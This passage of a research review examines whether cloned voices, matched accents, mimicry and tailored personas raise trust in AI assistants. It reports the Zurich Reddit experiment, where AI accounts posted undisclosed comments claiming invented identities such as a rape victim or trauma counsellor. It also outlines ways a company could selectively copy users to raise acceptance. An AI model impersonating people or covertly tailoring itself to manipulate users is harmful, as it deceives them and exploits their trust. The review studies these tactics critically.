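On a scale from 0 to 1, this predicts a rating of 0.50 for a voice with a similarity of 0, about 0.53 at 0.25, and about 0.61 at 0.5, so the second increase is larger than the first. Most strangers sound only moderately alike, so a study of natural voices may understate the effect a company could achieve by deliberately making its assistant sound more like each user. But ratings may not keep rising all the way to a perfect copy.

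Because Jaggy and colleagues did not alter the voices, the preference could also come from something that goes along with vocal similarity. A stranger who sounds like Daniel may be about his age and come from the same region, and Daniel may trust the stranger for those reasons. The trust game avoids this problem because the researchers randomly chose who would hear a clone. The two studies support each other, since Schanke and colleagues show an effect of cloning in a controlled setting and Jaggy and colleagues show a small preference of the same kind with ordinary human voices.

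Jaggy and colleagues also checked whether people prefer average voices, as they prefer averaged faces. They found no effect on liking and a negligible one on trust. Some earlier studies found blended voices more attractive, but the team suspects that blending had made those voices sound cleaner. Experiments with blended voices therefore need the same control as those with blended faces.

University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that's powerful — and dangerous* (2026) describes a larger project on persuasion by the marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Marketing Research*. They began with 14 seasons of *Shark Tank*, a television programme where entrepreneurs pitch to a panel of investors, and measured how close each entrepreneur's timbre was to the investors'. Entrepreneurs did better with investors who sounded like them. However, they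 may also have shared a background with those investors, who might have responded to that instead of the voice.

The team then analysed more than 2,000 crowdfunding campaigns on Kickstarter. They had no recordings of the backers, so they measured how close each campaigner's voice was to the average voice of the target population. Campaigns did better when the campaigner's voice was closer to that average. Hyun attributes this to average voices sounding familiar to more people. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Jaggy and colleagues' finding that average voices are no more likable and hardly more trustworthy. Other differences between campaigns may partly explain the Kickstarter result, or perhaps people give money to voices that they would not rate any higher.

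Four experiments with advertisements followed. In an interview for Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), Hyun says the AI voices resembled participants' own without being exact copies. The similar voices were more persuasive, even after the researchers accounted for gender and pitch. This makes it less likely that matching gender explains the clone's whole effect in the trust game.

Hyun adds that similarity matters most when listeners have no other way to evaluate what they hear. The voting studies fit this, since resemblance helped only politicians whom participants did not know. This also suggests that Daniel's assistant would pose the most risk to people who have never compared fund fees. Unlike someone who knows what an index fund costs, they can't judge the recommendation itself and have little to go on except how the adviser comes across.

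### Accents

A company can match an accent with a few ready-made voices, without recording anyone. Unlike timbre, an accent indicates where a speaker comes from and often suggests a social class, so listeners' attitudes to those groups affect how they hear the voice. Schanke and colleagues recruited only in North America, partly to keep accent out of their results.

*Similarity is More Important than Expertise* (Dahlbäck, Wang and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people prefer a speaker who shares their accent to one who is likely to know more. The researchers asked 48 American and 48 Swedish students to evaluate a travel website where speakers recommended places in New York or Stockholm. All the recordings were in English, half by Americans and half by Swedes. The researchers invented the places so that the recommendations for the two cities could be identical apart from the names. Participants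 gave ratings from 1 to 10.

| Listeners | Speaker's accent | Liking of the voice | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | American | 6.97 | 6.69 |
| American | Swedish | 5.94 | 6.08 |
| Swedish | American | 5.78 | 5.96 |
| Swedish | Swedish | 6.08 | 6.35 |

Both groups preferred their own accent and thought the information was more valuable when they heard it in that accent, even though they recognised that local speakers knew the city better. Participants rated the Swedish speakers' familiarity with Stockholm at 7.86 and the American speakers' at 7.14.

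The title overstates the result somewhat. These averages combine the two cities, so they don't show how the American students rated Swedes and Americans on Stockholm, where similarity and expertise conflict. The preference was also stronger among Americans, who liked the American voices better by about one point, while Swedes liked the Swedish ones better by only 0.3. Americans may simply have found native speakers easier to follow. Dahlbäck and colleagues also acknowledge a sensible reason to listen to a compatriot, who may know less about the city but more about what visitors from home enjoy.

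They also describe an earlier study in which Swedish and American users admitted to much more socially undesirable behaviour when a voice interface had their own accent. If that holds for current assistants, a matched accent could lead users to reveal more to a company as well as trust it more.

People do not always prefer their own accent. In *Impact of English Regional Accents on User Acceptance of Voice User Interfaces*, Niculescu, White and colleagues (2008) built two virtual help-desk assistants that gave the same information, one with a Singaporean accent and one with a British accent. 64 native Singaporeans ranked the British one higher for speech quality, politeness, ease of dialogue and trustworthiness, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the Singaporean one. Accent prestige theory may explain this result. As Ng and Cheng (2024) describe it in *The social evaluation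 of accents and perceived social influence in Singapore*, people sometimes regard a foreign accent as more prestigious than their own and credit its speakers with better qualities.

Prestige can have the same effect on listeners who speak the dominant accent of their own country. In *The influence of accent and device usage on perceived credibility*, Pycha and Zellou (2024) played synthetic voices to 199 American students who believed they were testing a new smart speaker. The voices gave correct and incorrect answers to questions such as how dangerous e-cigarettes are. The 117 students who rarely or never used voice assistants rated answers in a British accent as more accurate and believable than answers in an American one, by 3.7 points out of 100. The 82 who used assistants at least monthly showed no such preference.

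Pycha and Zellou's experiment bears more directly on overreliance than the trust game does because it included wrong answers. Students rated the accuracy of correct answers at an average of 70 in either accent, but a British accent made wrong answers more credible, with an average rating of 62 compared with 58 in an American accent. A study of overreliance should look for this kind of effect, but this result is fragile. The accent reliably narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers on only one of the eight kinds of rating the researchers collected. The students also rated the answers without having to act on them.

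The difference between frequent and infrequent users fits Heyselaar's suggestion that people treat a technology socially only while it is new to them. In the same experiment, frequent users found the voices more trustworthy overall, whatever the accent, so experienced users are not necessarily more cautious. They may stop paying attention to the accent because they already trust the assistant.

Accent may also influence how people use an assistant without changing how they rate it. In *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning*, Ravi, Stevens and colleagues (2026) gave groups of teachers a conversational agent, built on a large language model, that spoke with a British, an Indian or an African American accent. The model's instructions were otherwise the same. The 33 teachers' survey ratings of how competent, polite or distinctive the agent seemed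 showed no statistically significant differences between accents. In recordings of the sessions, though, teachers tended to use the British-accented agent as a tool and to treat the other two as members of the group. The sample was very small, and a different researcher supervised the groups for each accent, so some of the contrast may be due to the supervisors.

These results suggest that an assistant trained on users' approval would not necessarily come to sound like each of them. Its timbre might move toward the user's own, if people do prefer voices like theirs, but its accent would move toward whichever one the user rewards. A student in New York might end up with an American voice and a customer in Singapore with a British one. Both changes would be presentation-layer personalization, even though only the American voice resembles the user's own.

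### Voices the listener already knows

Software can also clone the voice of someone the listener loves or trusts. Nautilus reports that a man called Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian, and said a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter Sarah. He played a short recording of what sounded like Sarah in a panic, and Del Mastro wired him $5,400. When Sarah did not appear at the agreed place, Del Mastro called her, found that she was at work, and realized she had been defrauded.

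Listeners are not good at detecting cloned voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), Barrington, Cooper and Farid report that participants judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80% of the time. A parent who hears a few frightened words over the phone is even less likely to notice that the voice is cloned.

The fraud depends on a false belief about who is speaking, not on the voice's similarity to the listener's. Daniel, by contrast, knows that he is talking to an assistant. But an assistant could also use a familiar voice openly. *Digital Lyrebirds* cites research on voice interfaces that speak in the voices of friends and family. If Daniel chose to hear financial advice in his sister's voice, nobody would be deceiving him, but he might still trust the advice partly because he trusts her.

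It may be hard to tell whether people trust a voice because it resembles their own or because it resembles that of someone familiar. Jaggy and colleagues note that close relatives often have similar voices, so a voice blended with Daniel's may remind him of his brother. He might trust it because it sounds like him, or because it sounds like someone he has relied on since childhood. To test this, experimenters could ask participants how well they get on with a sibling, then play them clones of their own voice, the sibling's and a stranger's. As with faces, the family explanation predicts that people who distrust their siblings would trust neither their own cloned voice nor their sibling's more than the stranger's.

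## What happens when an agent copies the user's behaviour?

Software can blend a face or clone a voice before a conversation begins, and the result stays the same throughout. Mimicry happens during the conversation and depends on what the user does. An assistant that copies Daniel's nods and pace of speech has to track his head and measure each sentence as he says it.

People copy each other's postures, gestures and speech without meaning to, which psychologists often call a "social glue" that builds rapport. Much of the evidence comes from experiments where a trained actor either copies a participant or avoids doing so. *The Reverse Chameleon Effect* (Casasanto, Casasanto and colleagues, 2020) explains why this method may exaggerate the benefit. The actors know what the experimenters hope to find. An actor who avoids copying also has to suppress a normal habit and may seem awkward, which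 would make the copying actor look good by comparison. An animated agent can copy or not copy with equal ease.

### Replaying head movements

In the typical experiment, sensors record how the participant's head turns, nods and tilts, and the agent makes the same movements a few seconds later. If h(t) is the position of the participant's head at time t and d is the delay, the position of the agent's head is

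agent(t) = h(t − d)

The agent repeats a participant's nod four seconds later. In the control condition, it replays another person's movements, which look just as natural but are unrelated to what the participant has just done.

*Digital Chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2005) was the first study to show that a nonhuman agent could gain influence by copying movements. *Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too* (Jarrett, 2005) reports that 69 students wore virtual reality helmets and listened to an agent speak for 195 seconds about a proposed campus security policy. The agent copied some students' head movements with a four-second delay, and for the others it replayed the previous student's movements. The students it copied rated it as more persuasive and likeable than the others did. All the students knew the agent was artificial.

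*When computers mimic us, we love what we hear* (2005) also reports that students facing the copying agent generally kept it in view, while the others sometimes turned away. Perhaps copying persuaded them only because it kept their attention on the speech. The students also had nothing at stake and gave their ratings after a single short speech.

In 2016, two researchers at University College London tested the idea more strictly in a pair of published experiments. In the first, participants took turns describing photographs with an animated woman on a projector screen. Each participant met two such agents, one that copied their head and torso movements and one that replayed a recording. The copying was delayed by one second for some participants and three seconds for others.

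The 50 participants in the analysis felt more rapport with the copying agent (p = .02), but the effect was not significant after correction for the number of measures. They did not trust it more. They also did not rate it as more similar to themselves, which suggests that any benefit of mimicry does not come from similarity-attraction.

The researchers preregistered the second experiment and included 40 participants, enough for a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first experiment. The participants came from Europe or East Asia, and each met two agents who looked European and two who looked East Asian. One agent in each pair copied the participant with a three-second delay. Participants also went through a virtual maze, where they could approach an agent for advice and choose whether to follow the advice.

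Copying had no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust, or on how often participants approached an agent or followed its advice. This was true whether or not the agent seemed to share their background. The data on rapport were almost four times as likely if copying had no effect as if it had one. Trust ratings were slightly higher for the copying agents, so a small effect on trust remains possible. The researchers concluded that their first result may have been a false positive.

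### Who notices the copying

In the first London experiment, 11 of 36 people noticed the mimicry with a one-second delay, but only 1 of 26 did with a three-second delay. In the second experiment, 8 of 48 noticed it with a three-second delay. The researchers left everyone who noticed out of their analyses, as Bailenson and Yee had done with 8 of their 69 students.

It makes sense to exclude people who notice the mimicry, since they may guess the purpose of the experiment and adjust their ratings. But if each participant meets only one kind of agent, as in the 2005 experiment, excluding them can create an effect where none exists. Suppose that copying makes no difference, and that each group contains 27 people who rate the agent 5 out of 7 and eight more observant people who rate it 4. Both groups average 4.77. In the copied group, the observant people notice the mimicry and the researchers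 exclude them, which raises that group's average to 5. The observant people in the control group have no mimicry to notice, so they stay in and that group's average remains 4.77. The London experiments avoid this problem because every participant met both kinds of agent.

Even so, the results apply only to people who did not notice the copying. A company cannot exclude the users who do notice. If those users resent the copying, as voters resented finding their own features in a candidate's picture, their resentment could cancel out any gain among the rest. Someone who talks to an assistant every day also has far more chances to notice than a study participant who encounters it once.

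People can fail to recognise a copy of their own behaviour even when they are looking for a machine. In *Detecting digital chameleons*, Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008) asked participants to tell another person from a computer program using only one simple kind of movement. When the program copied them, participants identified the human less often than chance, apparently because they took the copying as a sign of a human partner.

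### Copying the wrong side

If Daniel tilts his head to his right, an agent facing him can tilt its head to its own left, as his reflection would, or to its own right, which looks to Daniel like the opposite direction. Casasanto and colleagues compared the two in a virtual supermarket, where 117 Dutch speakers talked about groceries with an agent called VIRTUO. VIRTUO either mirrored their head movements after two seconds, copied them in the opposite direction after the same delay, or replayed the previous participant's movements.

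Participants rated VIRTUO less positively when he copied them on the wrong side than when he did not copy them (p = .04). They rated him more positively when he mirrored them than when he copied them on the wrong side (p = .005), but in the planned analysis, mirroring was not significantly better than no copying (p = .20). That last difference approached or reached significance only in analyses the researchers added after seeing the data.

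None of the participants reported noticing the mimicry, so a company whose avatar copied the wrong side might lose goodwill without receiving a complaint that identified the cause. In a second experiment, however, Bailenson, Yee and their co-authors found that people were more likely to notice mirror copying than other kinds, so the version people rate most highly may also be the hardest to hide.

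The effect may also depend on the task. In *Trusting digital chameleons* (Verberne, Ham and colleagues, 2013), participants played an investment game and a route planning game with agents that either copied their head movements or did not. Copying increased liking and trust in the route planning game but not in the investment game. The London researchers describe this as a difference between two agents, so the reason could be the agent rather than the task. Verberne and colleagues later found the same pattern with a virtual driver. Shared driving goals may explain that later result, but they played no part in the 2013 study.

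### Pace, pitch and loudness

A voice assistant can copy how someone speaks without a camera. Researchers call it *entrainment* when speakers become more alike in features such as pace, pitch and loudness. In *An empirical study of the effect of acoustic-prosodic entrainment*, Gálvez, Gravano and colleagues (2020) describe a system that measures each request and adjusts its reply by

change = m · (x − x̄) / x̄

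Here x is the user's current pace, pitch or loudness, and x̄ is the user's average from the previous game. The value of m is 1 for a helper that copies the user, −1 for one that does the opposite and 0 for one that does not adapt. If Daniel usually speaks at 4 syllables per second and asks a question at 4.8, a copying helper replies 20% faster than its normal pace. It follows his changes in pace but may not speak at the same speed as he does.

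The 98 participants, all native speakers of Argentine Spanish, played a card game for money. On each turn, they chose one of two helpers and had to follow her advice. The researchers told them that one helper was smarter, although both gave equally good advice. The table shows how often participants chose the copying helper in the first three of the study's four rounds.

| What the helper copied | Chosen over one that did not adapt | Chosen over one that did the opposite |
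|---|---|---|
| Pace | 43% | 50% |
| Pace, pitch and loudness | 48% | 57% |
| Pitch and loudness | 51% | 52% |

Only the 43% and 57% results differ significantly from an even split, and they do so in opposite directions. The test treats one person's many choices as independent, which makes both results look more certain than they are. When Gálvez and colleagues separated the three features, they found that people tended to stay with a helper who copied their loudness and to leave one who copied their pitch. If an assistant copied both, the two effects could offset each other.

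In *Prosodic entrainment and trust in human-computer interaction* (Beňuš, Trnka and colleagues, 2018), 32 Slovak participants played a wizard game in which two owl-like helpers gave conflicting advice. Participants more often followed the helper whose pace, pitch and loudness moved away from their own than the one that copied them, mainly because the women did so. The players' voices varied little, so the researchers exaggerated the changes in both helpers' voices to the same degree, turning a measured shift of 1–3% into one of 7%. Because both voices were exaggerated equally, the exaggeration alone may not explain the women's preference.

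More recent research focuses more on how people adapt to machines. *Will AI shape the way we speak?* (2025) cites many studies in which people adjusted their vocabulary, pitch or pace to match an artificial speaker. People do not always do this. In *Speech Entrainment in Multi-Party Conversations with a Digital Agent*, Mehlman, Zareno and colleagues (2026) recorded groups talking to an animated alien that a hidden operator controlled. Within each turn, adults' pitch and loudness grew closer to those of the other people, but not to the alien's. The alien kept hinting that it had sinister plans, which probably made people less likely to match it. If copying builds rapport between people partly because it is mutual, an assistant may gain less by copying a user who does not copy it back.

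An assistant may do better by responding to what users say than by copying how they say it. In *Hear You in Silence* (2026), an agent varied its pauses to suit the conversation instead of matching the user's pace. In conversations about careers, these pauses raised affect-based trust, apparently because the agent seemed to be thinking seriously about the problem, but they did not raise trust in its competence. The pauses did not raise affect-based trust in conversations about relationships.

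This finding also suggests a weakness in the experiments on head movements. An agent that replays a stranger's movements neither copies nor responds to the user, so people may prefer the copying agent simply because it reacts to them. Experimenters could test this by adding an agent that nods at suitable moments without copying anyone.

### Writing style

A chatbot can copy a user's writing from the messages alone. *Language style matching* measures this with function words, such as "the", "of" and "not", which people choose with little thought. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, use nine classes of them: personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, articles, conjunctions, prepositions, auxiliary verbs, common adverbs, negations and quantifiers. If a class makes up a share a of one person's words and b of the other's, the score for that class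 is

LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

If articles make up 8% of Daniel's words and 6% of the assistant's, the score for articles is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. The overall score is the average over the nine classes. This score is largely independent of content sycophancy, since "the fund is cheap" and "the fund is expensive" contain the same function words.

Language models copy style even when nobody designs them to. Blevins and colleagues had 16 models continue conversations from film scripts, radio interviews and dialogues about daily life. In 44 of the 48 combinations of model and source, the model's function words matched the previous speaker's more closely than a randomly chosen line's did. Models also often matched the length of the previous message more closely than the original human replies did.

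Models trained only to predict text generally copied more than those also trained to follow instructions. Approval training was therefore not the main source of the copying, just as it was not the main source of the content sycophancy that Yang and colleagues measured.

In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) tested deliberate copying by having 162 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For half of them, the chatbot had a fixed instruction to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the other half, the covert adaptation group, software analysed the function words in the user's last five messages before every reply and added an instruction, for example to adopt a casual tone.

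Participants were more satisfied with the static chatbot than with the one built to adapt to them (p = .009), and they found the static one more personal (p = .046). They even rated it as more adaptive, at 4.14 out of 5 compared with 3.74. The difference in trust was not quite significant (p = .056).

Brandt and Wang suggest that the shifts in style made the adaptive chatbot seem incoherent, though they did not test this directly. In their chat logs, the two chatbots matched users' style about equally well on average. The static one's score fell as the conversation went on, while the adaptive one's stayed steadier. The static chatbot was probably copying users anyway, as Blevins and colleagues' results would predict. The experiment is therefore evidence against rewriting a chatbot's instructions at every turn, but it can't show that people dislike being copied.

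The same experiment varied the chatbot's picture. Some participants saw no picture, some chose one of seven cartoon animals, and some wrote a description, such as a wise old owl with reading glasses, from which software drew an avatar. Those who created an avatar reported more rapport than those who chose one (3.96 versus 3.53 out of 5), but neither group differed significantly from people who had no avatar. Creating an avatar may have raised rapport, or choosing from a menu may have lowered it. The avatars were animals, so any benefit came from helping to make them and not from self-resemblance. Brandt and Wang tested seven outcomes, and neither this result nor the one for satisfaction would remain significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests.

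### Copying only the users who respond

Mimicry does not reliably increase trust or compliance. The best-known positive result comes from ratings that participants gave after a three-minute speech. When researchers recorded whose advice people sought or followed, mimicry sometimes helped, sometimes hurt and often made no difference.

An unreliable technique can still be profitable if a system learns which users it works on. Suppose that copying a user's pitch makes half of users five percentage points more likely to accept an offer and the other half five points less likely. An experiment in which the assistant copied everyone would find no average effect. But an assistant that tracked each user's responses could copy only the first half, which would raise the overall acceptance rate by 2.5 points.

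## Do personas tailored to the user raise trust and compliance?

A tailored persona requires only a few facts about the user, whereas copying a user's nods or pitch requires measuring them continuously. If Daniel is reserved, a company could give his assistant a reserved personality. It could also match his demographic traits, such as gender, age or ethnicity. Or it could invent a background for the assistant, so that it tells Daniel it also started saving late and knows how that feels. A reserved manner or a man's voice involves no false claim, but the invented background does, because an assistant has never saved for retirement.

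### Matching personality

Most experiments that match a persona's personality to the user's focus on extroversion, because listeners can hear it in a voice more reliably than other traits. In 2001, Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee adjusted a speech synthesiser's settings to make its voice sound extroverted or introverted. People preferred the voice whose personality matched their own, even when personality was irrelevant to what the voice was saying.

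Voices made this way may be caricatures. In *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions*, Hackney, Guarenti Zangari and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of real people instead. They chose the most and the least extroverted man and woman from 11 volunteers with usable recordings. They then had 388 students hear either the two men's voices or the two women's read a passage about job burnout.

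The students rated the extroverted woman's voice as more extroverted than the introverted woman's, but they did not hear a difference between the two men. Each category had only one speaker, so this may be due to the particular voices chosen. The introverted man, for example, had a noticeable Southern US accent. Students also tended slightly to hear their own level of extroversion in the first voice they heard. After correction for multiple tests, this was significant only among male students, with a correlation of 0.15. People may therefore find a voice similar to themselves partly because they project their own personality onto it.

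The same laboratory then tested whether people like a voice more when its personality matches their own. *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions* (Hackney, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) played the four voices to 146 students and found no significant correlation overall between a student's extroversion and how much they liked the first voice. This overall correlation is a poor test of matching, because if matching worked, extroverts would like the extroverted voices more and the introverted voices less, and the two patterns would cancel out when combined.

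When the two kinds of voice are analyzed separately, the correlation between students' extroversion and how much they liked the voice was close to zero (−0.02) for extroverted voices and 0.28 for introverted ones. More extroverted students therefore tended to like the introverted voices more, the opposite of similarity-attraction. However, the researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, and nearly half of the students heard the men's voices, whose personalities the earlier students could not tell apart. A clearer result was that students who heard a woman's voice first gave the extroverted one 3.35 out of 5 for likeability and the introverted one 2.79. On this evidence, a company would do better to give everyone the extroverted woman's voice than to match the voice to each user's personality.

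Matching the user's personality does no better in text. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people spent three to five minutes discussing a topic, such as whether space exploration is worth the money, with OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers instructed the model to be extroverted or introverted and to argue for or against. Participants found the model more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Sharing their personality had little or no effect, and introverts rated the introverted model as less trustworthy and less competent than the extroverted one.

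A company that wanted Daniel's trust would therefore gain more from an assistant that agreed with him than from one that matched his temperament. Agreeing with him is close to content sycophancy. The result covers only one personality trait and a single short conversation. Over months of use, a reserved assistant might suit a reserved person better, because a talkative one could become tiring.

### When a matched assistant gives false information

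The studies so far measured what people thought of an agent, not whether they relied on it when it was wrong. *Busting the one-voice-fits-all myth* (2023), by Eugene Snyder, S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues at Penn State and the New Jersey Institute of Technology, came closer to testing that. Their 401 participants rated their own extroversion, then heard a voice assistant give misinformation in answer to questions about COVID-19, including who should not get the vaccine.

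The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The control group heard an extroverted or an introverted voice, chosen at random. The customization group picked from five voices. The researchers told the personalization group that their voice matched their personality, but assigned it at random.

*Siri and Alexa Reimagined*, from Neuroscience News, reports that people found a voice assistant more attractive and trustworthy when they felt its personality was like their own, whether or not it actually was. The link between perceived similarity and credibility was stronger among those who had picked the voice themselves.

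The misinformation seemed to have the opposite of its intended effect. Of the 108 unvaccinated participants, 41 said afterwards that they would get the vaccine. NJIT reports that 25 of those 41 had heard a voice with a personality like their own, and that half of the unvaccinated people with a matched voice changed their minds. If both figures describe the same group, 50 unvaccinated people heard a matched voice, and 16 of the other 58 (28%) changed their minds. The researchers had expected matching to make people believe the misinformation more. Sundar suggests that people listen more carefully to a voice like their own, and so notice that it is trying to persuade them.

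Similarity can make an assistant more credible and also make people resist what it says, because the two results concern different kinds of similarity. Credibility rose with *perceived* similarity, while the changes of mind were associated with an *actual* match between a participant's questionnaire score and the voice. An introvert who happened to get an introverted voice counts as matched even if she didn't think it resembled her. Introverts in this experiment did not prefer introverted voices, so many of them may not have noticed the match, or it may not have affected how they felt.

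As with trust in the virtual driver Bob, it is unclear whether perceived similarity raised credibility, because people who already found the assistant credible may have decided that it was like them. The credibility ratings also came from all 401 participants, while the changes of mind came from only 108 of them. Matching could have made those 108 people more sceptical even though the sample as a whole gave higher ratings to assistants that seemed familiar.

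The resistance may not be real. Every group heard misinformation, so the experiment cannot show how many people would have changed their minds without it, perhaps just from being asked to think about vaccination. The paper's abstract links the 38% who changed their minds to automatic matching, but that is the rate for all unvaccinated participants (41 out of 108), matched or not. Comparing matched with unmatched participants is more useful, and gives a gap of 22 percentage points with a margin of error of about 18. That gap appeared in a subgroup and in a direction that nobody predicted. Sundar says that others should replicate the study before anyone applies the findings.

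### Matching gender, age and ethnicity

A company needs only two voices to match a user's gender, and many users state their gender when they sign up. University of Michigan's *Sound familiar?* (2025) describes an online study in which more than 300 American drivers watched six short videos of a self-driving car whose voice explained its actions. After each video, they rated their *cognitive trust*, or belief that the car was capable and reliable, and their *affective trust*, or emotional bond with it. Both were higher when the voice matched the driver's gender. Matching the driver's age mainly raised affective trust.

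Stereotypes accounted for some of the effect. A voice that matched the driver's gender and also fitted traditional gender roles raised both kinds of trust, while one that matched only the driver's gender mainly raised affective trust. People's confidence in the car's abilities seems to have depended partly on which gender they expect to be good at driving. If they associate driving with men, a matched voice would raise a man's confidence in the car more than a woman's. Nobody in the study rode in the car or had to decide whether to take the wheel, so the results concern trust ratings, not compliance.

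Mohammed, McCarthy and colleagues (2026), in *The Personalization Paradox*, had people follow an agent's instructions. Each of their 25 participants built four structures out of 28 magnetic blocks, guided by a life-sized virtual instructor that ran on GPT-4o and appeared on a transparent screen across the table. The instructor was different each time:

| Instructor | Gender | Voice | Personality |
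|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | Opposite to the participant's | A real instructor's | The real instructor's |
| Gender match | Same | The real instructor's | The real instructor's |
| Gender and voice match | Same | Clone of the participant's | The real instructor's |
| Full match | Same | Clone of the participant's | The participant's |

The fully matched instructor also imitated participants' filler words and habits of speech, which the researchers took from a three-minute recording. Participants had a stronger sense of being in the same place with this instructor than with any of the others, and they rated the experience higher than with the unmatched instructor or the one that matched only their gender. But they did not work significantly faster with it. The only significant difference in speed was that people were slower with the unmatched instructor than with the one that matched only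 their gender.

The researchers describe a trade-off between social presence and efficiency, and think the fully matched instructor slowed people down because it was chatty. When a block was in the wrong place, the unmatched instructor named the right square in two sentences, while a fully matched one began with "Umm, okay, let's see" and added reassurance. This explanation is plausible, but the data show only that full matching did not speed people up, not that it slowed them down. The researchers also write that participants overwhelmingly preferred the full match. In the statistical tests, participants ranked the unmatched instructor below the other three, but did not rank the full match significantly above the two partial ones.

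When the instructor already matched the participant's gender, also giving it a clone of the participant's voice brought no significant benefit on any measure, though a study of 25 people could easily have missed a modest one. The result still supports the suspicion that matching gender explains part of the cloned voices' effect in the trust game, where the default voice was male. The instructors in this study were also meant to help, so it doesn't show whether people would have followed wrong instructions from a matched instructor.

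Researchers have tested shared ethnicity less directly. In the second London mimicry experiment, apparently shared ethnicity did not change the effect of mimicry, but this does not show whether shared ethnicity builds trust by itself.

### Inventing a shared past

An AI can claim much more through an invented background than through a matched voice. The best-known case is an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran without telling the participants. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI to post comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to replies they find convincing.

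*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, describes a system that randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions, generated 16 possible replies, and had a language model compare them in a knockout tournament. An account that appeared to belong to a person then posted the winning reply after a delay of 10 minutes to three hours. The summary covers 478 posts, excluding any that were later deleted.

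| Source of the reply | Information used | Replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | The post | 17% |
| AI, personalized | The post and the author's inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| AI, community-aligned | The post, with a model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| People on the forum | Whatever they knew | 3% |

Another model inferred the personal details from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. Results for personalized and generic replies differed by only about one percentage point. If the 478 posts were evenly divided, that gap has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, so the experiment does not show that tailoring helped, although it could have missed a useful gain.

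The community-aligned replies, which copied the forum's own style, did only about half as well as the generic ones. They also came from a different model, so the style may not explain the difference.

None of the three conditions varied the persona, but the AI accounts claimed many identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* adds that the supposed victim, a man, played down the trauma of his assault.

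*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release them. In 43% of them, the AI claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a history of trauma. About 65% appealed to personal experience, and only 4% to formal qualifications.

It is unclear whether these inventions helped change people's minds, because the released comments are not labeled by condition and the researchers did not randomly assign which replies would include a false identity. Even if comments with an invented past earned more deltas, the reason might be that posts inviting personal stories came from people who were easier to persuade. Jaidka and Ahmed found that human commenters relied more on personal experience, relative to outside sources, than the AI did, which is some evidence that invention was not the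 main reason for the AI's success.

The personas were also not necessarily like the people they addressed. A persona that claims to be a trauma counsellor has authority on the subject without having anything in common with the reader, whereas an assistant that tells Daniel it started saving late claims to be like him. An experiment could separate the two effects by randomly adding to the same argument a claim of relevant experience, a claim of similarity to the reader, or neither. Volunteers would have to agree to some deception beforehand and be told the truth afterwards.

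The personalized replies did better than 98% of the forum's most experienced persuaders, but the comparison with human commenters is hard to interpret. Each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts, while the 3% success rate for people includes hurried responses. A delta also shows only that someone was willing to acknowledge a changed opinion in public that day, and the researchers did not check whether the change lasted.

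The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The moderators objected that nobody had consented and that the accounts had impersonated people, and they asked the university to block publication. The university first replied that the risks were minimal and that the findings were too valuable to justify suppressing the study, though its ethics commission had given the lead researcher a formal warning. Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not followed recommendations from the ethics committee.

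Reddit banned the accounts and, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, prepared legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, which the university described as their own choice, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). In an apology quoted in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they said they regretted the discomfort the study might have caused. They also permanently stopped using the data. They withdrew the results because of how they had obtained them, not because of an error in the analysis.

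### Tailoring the argument instead

A company with a profile of Daniel could use it to tailor the arguments instead of the persona. Some trials suggest that this works. Francesco Salvi and others had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81.7% higher than with a human debater. If a human debater succeeded in 40 of 100 debates, GPT-4 with this information would succeed in about 55.

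This figure compares personalized GPT-4 with a person, so part of it comes from GPT-4 being a good debater. It is often mistaken for the gain from personalization, which is only the difference between GPT-4 with and without the personal information. GPT-4's advantage over people was smaller without that information.

Eder and colleagues describe a series of studies by Sandra Matz and others in which messages a language model had tailored to the reader's personality were more effective than generic ones, especially for openness and extroversion. Almog Simchon and others found the same for political advertisements, though the effects on individuals were small. These results are more favourable to matching than the experiments with voices and chatbots. This may be because an advertisement tailored to an extrovert can offer different reasons, such as meeting people, while an extroverted voice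 reading a fixed script cannot.

### Personable agents and robotic ones

Whether a persona seems human may matter more than whether it resembles the user. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments in which the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni compared humanlike agents with robotic ones.

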